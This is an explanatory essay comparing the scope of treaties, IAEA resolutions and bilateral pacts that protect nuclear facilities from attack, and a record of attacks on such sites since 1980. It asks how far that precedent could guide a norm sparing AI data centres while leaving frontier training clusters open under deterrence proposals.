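# Which facilities a non-attack norm covers, from safeguarded reactors to frontier AI training clusters

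## What is a non-attack norm, and which facilities are in question?

A non-attack norm is a shared expectation, written into law or not, that states will not attack a certain class of facility. The best-developed one covers nuclear facilities, and states have been writing it into treaties, resolutions and pacts since 1977. No comparable norm covers data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind online services and artificial intelligence, although drones hit several of them in the Gulf in March 2026. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the nearest equivalent, a set of non-binding United Nations norms dating from 2015 onwards. Under these norms, states should not use cyber operations to damage critical public infrastructure, but the norms do not cover drone strikes.

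If states agreed to spare some AI data centres from attack, they would have to decide which ones. A government might be willing to spare the sites that answer customers' questions but still want the option of disabling the sites where a rival trains its most powerful models. That option is the core of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects behind them. Both kinds of site are warehouses full of chips and look alike from the outside. The people who drafted the nuclear rules faced a similar problem, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and they did not all solve it the same way.

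### What a norm can rest on

A treaty is the strongest basis for a non-attack norm, but it binds only the states that join. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, restricts attacks on nuclear power stations. Mayhew (2025), in *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities*, counts 174 parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran are not among them.

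Resolutions are easier to get but weaker. In 1983 the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, declared that the law should explicitly prohibit all armed attacks on nuclear installations "devoted to peaceful purposes". As Mayhew points out, declarations like this express political will but create no legal duty.

Two states can also make their own pact, as India and Pakistan did in 1988, when each promised not to damage the other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every 1 January since 1992, most recently in 2026, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

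A norm can also rest on little more than habit. NDTV paraphrases Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, as saying that there is an established norm against attacking nuclear facilities, and Diplomatic Courier describes decades of imperfect work to build one. But it is hard to tell whether a state that leaves a nuclear site alone is respecting a norm or just fears radioactive fallout. When Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, it reportedly held back from striking the enrichment plant at Fordow because it feared a radiological release, according to the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025). The United States bombed Fordow about a week later.

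These texts define the facilities they cover differently. Article 56 defines them by their function, generating electricity, while the IAEA resolution defines them by the purpose they serve. The India-Pakistan pact covers both military and peaceful sites and has no verification, so neither government has to judge what the other's buildings are for. The parties to an agreement on data centres would have to choose among methods like these, and their choice would determine how much each side needs to know about the other.

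### The law of war and the law on resort to force

Two separate bodies of international law apply to any attack. The law on resort to force governs whether a state may use force at all. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the use of force, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how states fight once fighting has begun, and it binds both sides regardless of who started the fighting.

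The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives two practical reasons for keeping the two apart. Civilians under bombardment are not responsible for their government's decision to go to war, so their protection should not depend on it. The states in a war also never agree on which is the aggressor, so a rule that depended on their agreement would restrain nobody.

A single strike can therefore pass one test and fail the other. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a guide to targeting law in that war, takes the view that they broke Article 2(4) by doing so, but it also treats weapons systems as lawful targets by nature. On that view, destroying an Iranian missile launcher in open desert would comply with the law of war while forming part of an illegal use of force. Commentators disagree about whether the resort to force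 was illegal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also questioned whether the war had a legal foundation, whereas Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends three grounds as plausible. Conversely, a state that is lawfully defending itself still breaks the law of war if it deliberately bombs a working school.

The distinction matters here because non-attack rules draw on both bodies of law. Article 56 belongs to the law of war. When the IAEA's General Conference returned to the subject in 1985, it also appealed to the UN Charter, calling any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility a violation of the Charter's principles. A MAIM-style strike would probably come in peacetime and without warning, so it would first raise a question about resort to force. Scholars disagree about whether the law of war governs the opening strike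 or only what follows it; the Lieber Institute article argues, more convincingly, that it governs both. If the other camp is right, a rule for data centres based only on the law of war would not cover the opening strike, which its drafters had most reason to worry about.

### What the law of war lets an attacker hit

Attackers may strike only military objectives. An object counts as one only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian objects.

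Lawyers apply this test to one object at a time. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that a state cannot declare its enemy's whole energy sector a target, and that words like "critical" or "essential" don't change an object's status in either direction, though its status can change over time. The girls' school in Minab that a Tomahawk missile struck on the first day of the 2026 war had once been a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but it had been a school for years, so it was a civilian object. Even when the target is a military objective, the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must hold off if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain (the rule of proportionality).

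Some objects also have special protection, which shields a named kind of object even when it is a military objective. Article 56 gives this protection to nuclear power stations, within limits, and Article 54 of the same Protocol gives it to things civilians need to survive, such as drinking-water installations. People who propose a ban on attacking data centres would usually need special protection for them, because attacking an ordinary civilian data centre is already prohibited.

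The term "dual-use" is common in arguments about targeting, but it is not a legal category. People apply it both to facilities that serve civilians and soldiers today and to facilities that serve civilians today but could serve a military end later. The law of war treats the two differently. A power plant that supplies a military command post contributes to military action, no matter how much of its output goes to homes. The effect on those homes is considered only when assessing proportionality. Potential military use counts for much less. An attacker who relies on an object's "purpose", meaning its intended future use, needs reliable evidence that the enemy intends to use it that way.

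Just Security illustrates this with the Ukrainian drone strikes of July 2026 on two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. President Zelensky justified the strikes by saying that the warehouses supplied components for drones. The warehouses were contributing to Russian military operations if they regularly sent parts to the military, but they remained civilian objects if they merely stocked off-the-shelf electronics that the military might buy.

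Nuclear diplomacy, by contrast, has always been concerned with a facility's potential. A government that fears a neighbour's enrichment plant mostly fears what the plant could make next year. States also fear frontier AI mostly for what it could do, so the law of war, which considers actual and intended use, does not address that fear very directly.

### Nuclear facilities and safeguards

A power reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to generate electricity. The largest plant in Europe, at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, has six reactors with a combined capacity of 5,700 megawatts, according to Carlson's *Prohibition of military attacks on nuclear facilities*. A research reactor is usually much smaller and produces neutrons for experiments or isotopes for medicine instead of electricity.

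An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily. Most power reactors need uranium with a few per cent uranium-235 and weapons need about 90 per cent, but the same type of machine can produce both. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a bomb. A weapons site is where a state designs, builds or stores the bombs.

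Völkerrechtsblog's *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (2026) ranks nuclear facilities by the harm an attack could cause. Operating power plants come at the top, along with the more dangerous spent-fuel pools and some reprocessing and waste sites, because they hold a great deal of radioactive material and many of them depend on constant cooling. Many research reactors rank well below these. A ranking by usefulness to a weapons programme would instead put enrichment plants near the top and ordinary power reactors some way down.

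Article 56 follows the first ranking because it exists to prevent radioactive releases (and floods, since it also covers dams). This makes it awkward to extend to AI. Losing a data centre can hurt civilians who depend on the banks and payment systems it supports, but a fire there does not contaminate neighbouring countries. The concern that carries over from the nuclear case is about what a facility might produce.

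Safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, address that concern. They are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A state declares what material it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. A discrepancy is a warning. Safeguards cannot defend a site or physically stop a government from taking the material, and they depend on access. In September 2025, *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) reported that the agency still could not verify what had happened to about 440.9 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60 per cent, because Iran had blocked inspections at key sites since the June attacks. Newsday reported that the IAEA's board was still demanding access the following June so that inspectors could rule out "diversion of nuclear material".

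A proposal made in the 1980s at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, would have joined the two ideas by protecting exactly those sites that inspectors had checked. Carlson records that the work went no further.

### Data centres, training and inference

A data centre is a large building full of computers. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes long halls of server racks behind a plain warehouse exterior, with heavy cooling equipment and backup generators. There are more than ten thousand data centres in the world, and most have little to do with AI. They store files, process payments and host websites on general-purpose processors. A traditional data centre might draw around twenty megawatts.

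AI work needs specialised chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A rack of these chips can use over a hundred kilowatts, while a rack of ordinary processors uses five to fifteen.

Training creates or improves a model. The computers run examples through it, measure how far its output falls from the target, and adjust its internal numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) to narrow the gap, repeating this for weeks or months. Engineers measure the total computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Inference is running the finished model, with those numbers fixed, to produce an answer or an action.

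A frontier training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips that a developer uses to train the most capable models. The Modern War Institute puts such clusters at over 100,000 chips and expects a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt, enough for a city. A commercial inference data centre mainly runs finished models for paying customers and, by the same account, needs about half as much power.

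A half share of the power does little to distinguish training sites from inference sites, because training and inference are kinds of work that can move between sites. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes developers both building and deploying frontier systems on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Brookings adds that training used to dominate spending on this infrastructure, but inference and continuing research now appear to take a growing share. Armed forces also rent computing from commercial providers, and *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that the same data centres carry both civilian and military workloads. A site can therefore mix training with inference and also serve both civilian and military customers, and a rule that separated one pair would not necessarily separate the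 other.

Despite these difficulties, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does draft a line. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large-scale training while keeping today's AI applications available. That line is meant to regulate AI development. Far more would depend on a line that decides which buildings a state may bomb, and states would have to apply it in worse conditions and with less trust.

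Whether the nuclear norm could serve as a model for AI facilities depends on three things. First, its scope has to be defined, since treaties, resolutions and pacts draw the line between protected and unprotected sites differently, and states have bombed sites on either side of it. Second, someone has to show that AI facilities can be sorted in a similar way, by features that a rival could check. Third, because data centres can switch between civilian and military use, one that qualified for protection when the inspectors left would have to still qualify when a war began.

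## Which nuclear facilities do the written rules protect?

Four treaties forbid attacks on nuclear facilities, and the IAEA's General Conference has adopted several texts on the subject. They protect different facilities because their drafters had different reasons for protecting them. Some cover sites where an attack could release radioactive material. Others cover sites that serve a peaceful purpose, that international inspectors check, or that their owner has put on a list. The choice of criterion matters most for plants that could make bomb material. The treaty rules on radioactive release name only power stations, so they don't protect an enrichment plant that supplies reactor fuel, but such a plant could still qualify under other rules as peaceful, inspected or listed.

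### Harm: power stations that could release radiation

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations", even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe losses among civilians. The ban also covers other military objectives at or near a station, such as an ammunition depot, if hitting them could have the same result.

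Whether an attack is prohibited depends on the harm it could cause, even if that harm does not occur. Carlson warns that a belligerent might later defend a strike by pointing out that it caused no severe losses, and calls this argument a distortion of the text.

Article 56 applies only where an attack could cause a release, so a reactor's protection can change over its life. A station under construction, with no nuclear fuel on site, has nothing to release, so Article 56 does not cover it, although it is normally still an ordinary civilian object. Iran's Bushehr reactors were unfinished when Iraq bombed them in the 1980s. A station that has shut down is a harder case because its fuel goes on producing heat. Mayhew reports that every reactor at Zaporizhzhia was in shutdown by early 2025, but Carlson estimates that the fuel needs reliable cooling for many months, perhaps a year or more. Article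 56 presumably covers the plant for at least that long.

The article does not cover research reactors, enrichment plants, reprocessing plants or waste stores. According to Carlson, the negotiators first meant power stations as an example, then failed to agree on extending the rule to anything else. The narrow scope therefore does not mean they judged other sites safe to bomb. Carlson wants states to reconsider whether to cover the more dangerous ones, such as large research reactors, reprocessing plants and stores of spent fuel or high-level waste.

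A site left out of Article 56 lacks that article's special protection, but the omission does not make it a lawful target. A plant that makes fuel for civilian reactors is a civilian object like any other, and if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using it for military action, Article 52 of the same Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

A power station can lose its special protection only if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. Commentators disagree about how broad this exception is. Mayhew considers it narrow and cites the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which points out that an attacker could cut the power lines instead. Völkerrechtsblog calls it elastic. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition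 of Attack*, expects belligerents to exaggerate the military value of power plants to use the exception.

Mayhew is right about the wording. An attacker could nearly always stop the supply by striking lines and substations instead, so one applying the rule honestly would rarely satisfy the second condition. But the attacker's own lawyers decide whether the exception applies, and no court reviews their decision before the strike. Völkerrechtsblog therefore argues that any state relying on the exception should have documented its evidence about that particular plant beforehand. Even if a plant loses its special protection, the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions still apply, and Mayhew thinks a strike that spread contamination would almost certainly break them.

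Both Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol, so Article 56 applies to the fighting around Zaporizhzhia. Russia withdrew from the Protocol's fact-finding commission in 2019 but kept its other obligations. Article 56 does not bind the United States, Israel or Iran, so it did not govern their strikes on one another in 2025 and 2026. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed the Protocol without ratifying it, which in Carlson's view obliges them not to defeat its object and purpose, a much vaguer duty than Article 56 imposes. According to NPEC's *What Is America's Obligation to Avert Targeting Power Reactors*, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual describes electric power stations as generally important enough to count as military objectives.

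Additional Protocol II deals with civil wars. Its Article 15 repeats the ban for the same three kinds of structure and has no exception for military support, but it does not mention other targets nearby. Mayhew counts 169 parties, again without the United States, Israel or Iran. The IAEA's *Prohibition of All Armed Attacks Against Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes* (1991) describes reports of threats to the Krsko nuclear power plant that year, when Yugoslavia was breaking apart, and notes that Article 15 bound the country. The agency's acting head wrote to Yugoslavia's president on 4 July asking him to confirm that no military action would endanger the plant. The foreign ministry replied four days later that the plant's safety was a continuing concern. The agency knew of no damage to the plant.

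States outside both protocols must still follow customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states consistently do and accept as binding. The relevant rule, Rule 42 in the ICRC's study of customary law, requires attackers to take "particular care" when striking dams, dykes, nuclear power stations or installations near them, to avoid releasing dangerous forces and causing severe civilian losses. It applies in wars between states and in civil wars. Rule 42 is much weaker than Article 56. Under Rule 42, a commander who has established that a power station is a military objective may attack it if they take that care, while Article 56 would normally prohibit the attack.

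The IAEA's General Conference also adopted the harm criterion once, in 1987, when it said that states needed to prohibit attacks on installations from which radioactive releases with grave consequences could occur. That wording would cover the large research reactors and spent-fuel stores that Article 56 omits. It would also cover a military reactor, because the 1987 resolution does not contain the phrase "devoted to peaceful purposes", which is in the titles of the 1983 and 1985 resolutions.

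### Peaceful purpose: the IAEA texts of 1983, 1985 and 2009

The 1983 resolution aimed to fill the gap in Article 56. Its preamble notes that Protocol I covers peaceful power stations but not other installations "also devoted to peaceful uses". The General Conference wanted a ban on attacking all of them and urged member states to adopt binding rules. The ban would protect research reactors, fuel factories, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, so long as their purpose was peaceful.

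The 1985 resolution treated both attacks and threats of attack as violations of the UN Charter's principles and international law, but again urged states to adopt binding rules against them. There is a slight tension here, because states had less need for a new prohibition if attacks were already illegal. The resolution probably called for one anyway because the Charter's ban on force has an exception for self-defence, and a specific rule about nuclear sites would have ruled out some justifications for attack that the general ban leaves open.

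The latest text, the IAEA's *Prohibition of armed attack or threat of attack against nuclear installations* (2009), is formally a decision, though it is sometimes called a resolution. It notes the 1985 language and records that member states discussed the subject and gave their views on its importance, but it contains no new commitment. Carlson mentions that the 2010 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) nonetheless called on all states to abide by the decision.

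None of these three texts makes safeguards a condition of protection. The 1983 resolution uses the word "safeguarded" once, in a passage on worldwide disarmament quoted from the agency's statute. The 1985 resolution expresses confidence in safeguards as a reliable way to verify peaceful use, and offers the agency's help with "technical and safeguards aspects" of a future treaty. The 2009 decision does not mention safeguards.

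None of them defines "devoted to peaceful purposes" either, which is a problem for enrichment plants. The owner of a plant will say that it makes reactor fuel, but if the plant does that for ten months and makes weapons material for two, its purpose isn't obvious. The 1985 preamble implies that inspectors could settle such disputes, but the resolution gives a peaceful plant that has never been inspected the same claim to protection as one under constant surveillance.

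### Inspected status: the 1990 resolution

In 1990, the IAEA General Conference voted on whether a resolution on attacks against nuclear installations should refer only to safeguarded facilities. Iran's draft used the word "safeguarded" in two paragraphs, and India moved to replace it with "peaceful". According to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1990), the Indian delegate argued that the main concern was radioactive release, and that the danger was the same whether or not a site was under safeguards.

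That is a good argument if the rule is meant to prevent contamination. Egypt's delegate replied that the Indian wording was unacceptable because all non-military installations were supposed to be under safeguards anyway. The Netherlands threatened to withdraw its support for the whole draft if the amendment passed. The amendment failed by 55 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. India and Pakistan voted for it. Both ran nuclear programmes outside the NPT, which requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, so both had sites that a rule limited to safeguarded facilities would leave out. Iran, an NPT member, voted against the amendment.

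The resolution then passed with 46 votes in favour, 7 against and 28 abstentions. Cuba and Chile said they abstained because it covered only safeguarded installations. The United States voted against it because, its delegate said, the agency had neither the competence nor the mandate to deal with armed attacks, which were a matter for the Security Council or the Conference on Disarmament.

One international text does single out inspected sites, and a large majority chose that wording deliberately, but neither of the two relevant paragraphs prohibits an attack. The first recognises that an attack on a safeguarded facility would create a situation in which the Security Council "would have to act immediately". The second encourages states to offer peaceful assistance to the victim. A state with inspected facilities would get a faster response and some help, but even the faster response depends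 on the Security Council, where two of the five permanent members (the United States and France) had just voted against the resolution and a third, the United Kingdom, had abstained.

The same debate raised the smaller question of when protection should begin. Iran's draft covered facilities "in operation or under construction". Italy's delegate asked when a building site becomes a nuclear facility, and Iraq's delegate objected that the term already had a definition in safeguards practice, which did not fit unfinished plants. A rule for AI would raise the same question, since a state that wanted to stop a rival's training run would have a strong reason to strike before the cluster was switched on.

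### Every nuclear site, or every site on the list

Two treaties protect nuclear facilities regardless of their purpose. One is the *African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Treaty* (1996), or Treaty of Pelindaba, which has been in force since 2009. Under Article 11, each party undertakes not to take, assist or encourage any action aimed at an armed attack on nuclear installations in the zone, whether "by conventional or other means". The article has no exception for military use. *Through the Sands of Time*, a paper for the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, points out that the treaty's definition of an installation covers named types of plant and any other place that holds fresh or irradiated nuclear material or significant quantities of radioactive material. This includes enrichment and reprocessing plants.

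A separate obligation requires the parties to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all their nuclear activities, and the treaty forbids them to develop or possess nuclear weapons, as NTI's *African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone (ANWFZ) Treaty (Pelindaba Treaty)* and the United Nations' *Treaty of Pelindaba* explain. The drafters could protect every installation in Article 11 because the rest of the treaty is supposed to ensure that none of them serves a weapons programme. But Article 11 does not withdraw protection from a state that violates these obligations. The article also binds only the treaty's parties. The nuclear-armed states promise in a separate protocol not to use nuclear explosives against the parties, but that promise does not cover a conventional air strike from outside the continent.

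India and Pakistan went further by protecting each other's sites without giving up their weapons programmes or allowing inspections. The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) prohibits each side from any direct or indirect action aimed at destroying or damaging "any nuclear installation or facility in the other country". The definition includes power and research reactors, facilities for fuel fabrication, uranium enrichment, isotope separation and reprocessing, "any other installations with fresh or irradiated nuclear fuel and materials in any form", and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material.

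NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* describes the sites on the exchanged lists as civilian. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement's text, which names enrichment and reprocessing without specifying what the product is for. In Mehmood's account, which fits the text better, the two governments exchange coordinates without distinguishing peaceful sites from military ones, and both countries still run enrichment and plutonium plants to make weapons material. It is less certain whether the pact covers sites where either country assembles or stores warheads. The phrase "materials in any form" seems broad enough, but neither country admitted to having a weapons programme in 1988 and the agreement never uses the word "weapon". Mehmood reports one theory that the drafters wrote "installation or facility" because "installation" suggested military sites and "facility" peaceful ones, so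 the phrase could cover both without saying so explicitly.

Article II requires each government to tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January and whenever there is a change. The most recent exchange, in January 2026, was the 35th in a row, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), by India's public broadcaster, News On AIR.

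Nobody checks the lists that India and Pakistan exchange. During the talks, Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts between the two sides. India suspected that this would lead to mutual inspections, which Pakistan had long proposed. Pakistan denied this, then dropped the clause to get an agreement. In January 1992, days after the first exchange, a news report quoted unnamed Pakistani officials as saying that India had left out important sites. Mehmood found no official confirmation of this claim, and notes that neither government has ever publicly accused the other of breaking Article II.

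It is unclear whether the agreement protects a site that its owner leaves off the list. Article I does not mention the list, so its wording protects a secret enrichment plant as much as a declared one. Article II refers to each party's "nuclear installations and facilities", which most people would take to mean all of them. Mehmood argues that each government may omit whatever it wants to keep secret, because the agreement does not state that the list must be complete. This is a weak interpretation of the text but probably an accurate account of how the pact works. A government that attacked an undeclared plant could say it did not know what the building was, and the owner could answer only by admitting what it had hidden.

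The lists are also imprecise. The only public ones, from 1999, give coordinates in degrees and minutes, without seconds. Rounding to the nearest minute leaves an error of about a kilometre in any direction, and the coordinates mark the centre of a circle two to five kilometres in radius. Mehmood therefore puts a site somewhere within three to six kilometres of the stated point, which at the upper end is an area of about 113 square kilometres. That is not much use for aiming a missile, which is Mehmood's answer to critics who fear that the lists make a surprise attack easier. The coordinates are still precise enough to mark an area on a map as off limits. Mehmood presumes that both armed forces do this in their planning and weapons systems, but acknowledges that military plans are secret.

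India proposed a wider pact in 1994 and again in 1998 that would also cover population centres and economic targets. Pakistan refused both times. Its conventional forces are weaker than India's, so it relies partly on the threat of nuclear strikes against such targets to deter an invasion. In 1994 it offered to discuss the idea if India also pulled back troops, long-range artillery, missiles and deep-strike aircraft, but India was not interested. Both countries were willing to give up attacks on nuclear sites, but Pakistan would not give up a threat its security depended on. A government that relied on MAIM to restrain its rivals would have the same reason to reject a list of protected sites that included their training clusters.

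### The instruments compared

The table shows which types of facility each instrument covers. "No" means that the instrument adds no protection beyond the ordinary law of war, which applies to every site.

| Instrument | Criterion | Power reactor | Research reactor | Enrichment plant | Reprocessing plant | Weapons site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Article 56 | Harm released | Yes, with an exception for military support | No | No | No | No |
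| Protocol II, Article 15 | Harm released | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Customary Rule 42 | Harm released | Particular care only | No | No | No | No |
| IAEA 1987 (not binding) | Harm released | Yes | If a grave release is possible | If a grave release is possible | If a grave release is possible | If a grave release is possible |
| IAEA 1983, 1985, 2009 (not binding) | Peaceful purpose | If peaceful | If peaceful | If peaceful | If peaceful | No |
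| IAEA 1990, on the response to an attack (not binding) | Inspected status | If safeguarded | If safeguarded | If safeguarded | If safeguarded | No |
| Pelindaba, Article 11 | Nuclear or radioactive material in the zone; members must accept inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The treaty bans them |
| India-Pakistan agreement | Nuclear or radioactive material, with a yearly list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it holds nuclear material |

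Delegates to the Conference on Disarmament faced the same choice in the 1980s, when they tried to draft a general treaty. Their three main options were to cover all nuclear facilities, only peaceful ones, or only those whose breach would cause mass harm.

Covering all nuclear facilities would have been the easiest rule to apply, because an attacker would need to know only that a site was nuclear, but it would also have protected bomb factories. Limiting the treaty to peaceful facilities would have excluded those factories, but somebody would have had to decide which facilities were peaceful. The mass-harm definition can be applied without knowing a site's purpose, because engineers can estimate a possible release from the type of reactor and the amount of radioactive material on site. It would protect a large military reactor but not many enrichment plants, whatever they were making.

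The 1991 IAEA report describes the negotiators as still looking for common ground between avoiding "undue military advantages" and avoiding mass destruction. These aims conflict when a weapons plant is also dangerous to bomb. Another suggestion at the conference was to protect only safeguarded sites. This would have addressed the first aim, because inspectors could vouch for each site, but it would have left out uninspected reactors that could contaminate just as much land. India made that complaint in Vienna in 1990.

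### Do the rules favour safeguarded sites?

The 1990 resolution protects safeguarded nuclear sites and leaves weapons-relevant ones open to attack. The treaties do not make this distinction, although people sometimes describe international rules as a whole this way.

Article 56 never mentions safeguards. It gives a power station that has never been inspected the same protection as one the IAEA visits every month, and it gives an enrichment plant under full safeguards no special protection. Its exception concerns electricity supplied to military operations, not weapons work, so a station that powered a city and also produced plutonium for bombs would, on the wording, keep its protection as long as its electricity did not directly support the fighting. The India-Pakistan agreement does not fit the summary, since it protects the plants that make material for both countries' weapons. Pelindaba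 requires its members to accept safeguards but does not make safeguards a condition for protecting any particular site.

The IAEA's 1983 and 1985 resolutions and its 2009 decision favour peaceful sites, and the 1985 and 1990 resolutions describe safeguards as a reliable way to tell which sites are peaceful. But "peaceful" and "safeguarded" are different categories, as the argument over India's amendment showed, and none of these texts is binding. The ordinary law of war also gives a bomb factory less protection than a fuel plant, because the bomb factory is a military objective and the fuel plant normally is not. That difference depends on what each plant does or is intended to do. An inspector's report would be useful evidence of this, but a clean report is neither necessary nor sufficient for protection.

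The nuclear precedent is therefore weakest for the AI rule that governments would most want, one that protects commercial data centres but not frontier training clusters. Such a rule would have to distinguish sites by the dangerous things they could produce, and no binding nuclear rule does that. The treaties in force either protect sites based on possible contamination or protect every nuclear site regardless of what it makes. The closest match is protection for sites that inspectors have checked, which appears only in two paragraphs of a resolution that did not prohibit anything.

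## Which nuclear facilities have been attacked, and did safeguards protect them?

Nearly every nuclear facility that a state has bombed since 1980 was under IAEA safeguards at the time. The main exceptions are a reactor that Syria built in secret and some enrichment sites that Iraq had hidden from inspectors. The Security Council relied on the site's safeguards when it condemned Israel's 1981 attack, but most later attacks on safeguarded sites drew a weaker response.

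The table lists the main cases. "Yes" under safeguards means the country had accepted IAEA inspection of the site, even if there was little to inspect yet, as at a half-built reactor.

| Target | Attacker | Operating? | Safeguards? | Reason given | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak research reactor, Iraq, 1980 | Iran | No, under construction | Yes | None | Almost none |
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel | No, under construction | Yes | Iraq was about to make nuclear weapons | Security Council and IAEA condemned it; IAEA suspended aid to Israel |
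| Bushehr power reactors, Iran, 1984–88 | Iraq | No, under construction | Yes | The war with Iran | No condemnation |
| Tuwaitha research reactors, Iraq, 1991 | US-led coalition | Yes, according to the US military | Yes | Removing Iraq's capacity to make weapons | No known complaint to the UN or IAEA |
| Al-Kibar plutonium reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israel | No, not yet fuelled | No, secret | Threat to Israel's existence | Very little protest |
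| Zaporizhzhia power station, Ukraine, since 2022 | Russia seized it | Yes when seized, since shut down | Yes | Russia's invasion | Several IAEA resolutions |
| Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants, Isfahan conversion plants, Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States | Yes | Yes | Threat to Israel's existence | Divided; no Security Council condemnation |
| Natanz again, and the Arak heavy-water plant, March 2026 | Israel and the United States | Natanz already badly damaged | Natanz yes, but Iran had shut inspectors out | The wider war on Iran | Divided |
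| Bushehr power station site, March–April 2026 | Not identified by the IAEA | Yes | Yes | None | IAEA appeals for restraint |
| Barakah power station, United Arab Emirates, May 2026 | Unconfirmed; drones came from Iraq | Yes | Yes | None | Security Council condemned it |

### Osirak and resolution 487

Osirak was a research reactor under construction at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, near Baghdad. Iranian jets hit Tuwaitha on 30 September 1980, days into the Iran-Iraq War, and damaged laboratories and pipework. The jets were probably returning from another raid, and according to some reports, the pilots may not have known what they were bombing. Other governments barely reacted, and Iraq did not take the matter to any international body that year.

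Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor on 7 June 1981. Its prime minister, Menachem Begin, said the reactor was about to start up and that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, mainly for use against Israel. He said Israel had to strike before the reactor started because bombing it afterwards would have spread radiation over Baghdad. Israel called the attack self-defence under the UN Charter.

The Security Council rejected that claim. On 19 June it unanimously adopted resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. In the preamble, the Council noted that Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and had accepted inspection of all its nuclear activities, that the IAEA had found the inspections satisfactory so far, and that Israel had not joined the NPT. The Council described the attack as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system and, as Mayhew notes, called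 on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards.

The inspections gave the Council an independent reason to doubt Israel's account of the reactor. They also made the attack a concern for other countries. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection and keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. They gain much less from that bargain if a neighbour can bomb an inspected reactor because its own intelligence service disagrees with the inspectors. This argument is strongest when the inspectors have given a country a clean report, as they had for Iraq in 1981 but not for Iran in 2025.

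Governments were less united about punishing Israel. The IAEA's General Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel in 1981 and agreed to consider suspending its membership rights if it did not comply with resolution 487. Israel did not comply, but the 1982 vote to suspend those rights fell short of the required two-thirds majority. The United States had threatened to review its role in the agency. US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had wanted to demand that Israel join the NPT and compensate Iraq, but the administration did little more than delay the delivery of four fighter jets. Mayhew records that in 1983 the General Conference decided to withhold research contracts and stop buying Israeli equipment unless Israel withdrew its threat to attack nuclear facilities in Iraq and elsewhere.

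### Weaker responses, 1984 to 2007

Iraq bombed the unfinished reactors at Bushehr at least seven times between 1984 and 1988. Iran protested repeatedly and warned of a radioactive release. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, answered that the nuclear material at the site posed no significant hazard to the public. A text before the IAEA General Conference in 1985 attributed the growing number of attacks partly to the conference's failure to act on its 1983 resolution.

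Iraq was still campaigning against Israel over Osirak during these years. At the 1985 NPT review conference, it asked the other members to condemn the Israeli attack, and Iran insisted on mentioning the Iraqi attacks on Bushehr. The delegates attached both countries' statements to the final document to avoid adopting either.

A US-led coalition bombed Tuwaitha in January 1991, during the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and only months after the IAEA's 1990 resolution on attacks against safeguarded facilities. General Colin Powell announced that Iraq's two operating reactors were "gone". But Mayhew describes one of the reactors hit at Tuwaitha as non-operational, so it is unclear whether they were running at the time.

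The coalition relied on a Security Council resolution that authorised "all necessary means" to free Kuwait. Lawyers still question whether bombing research reactors served that aim. While the attacks continued, Iraq refused to tell the IAEA what had happened to its safeguarded material. No member state is known to have complained to the UN or the IAEA. US officials said their government had never committed to sparing nuclear facilities. The United States bombed more Iraqi nuclear sites in 1993.

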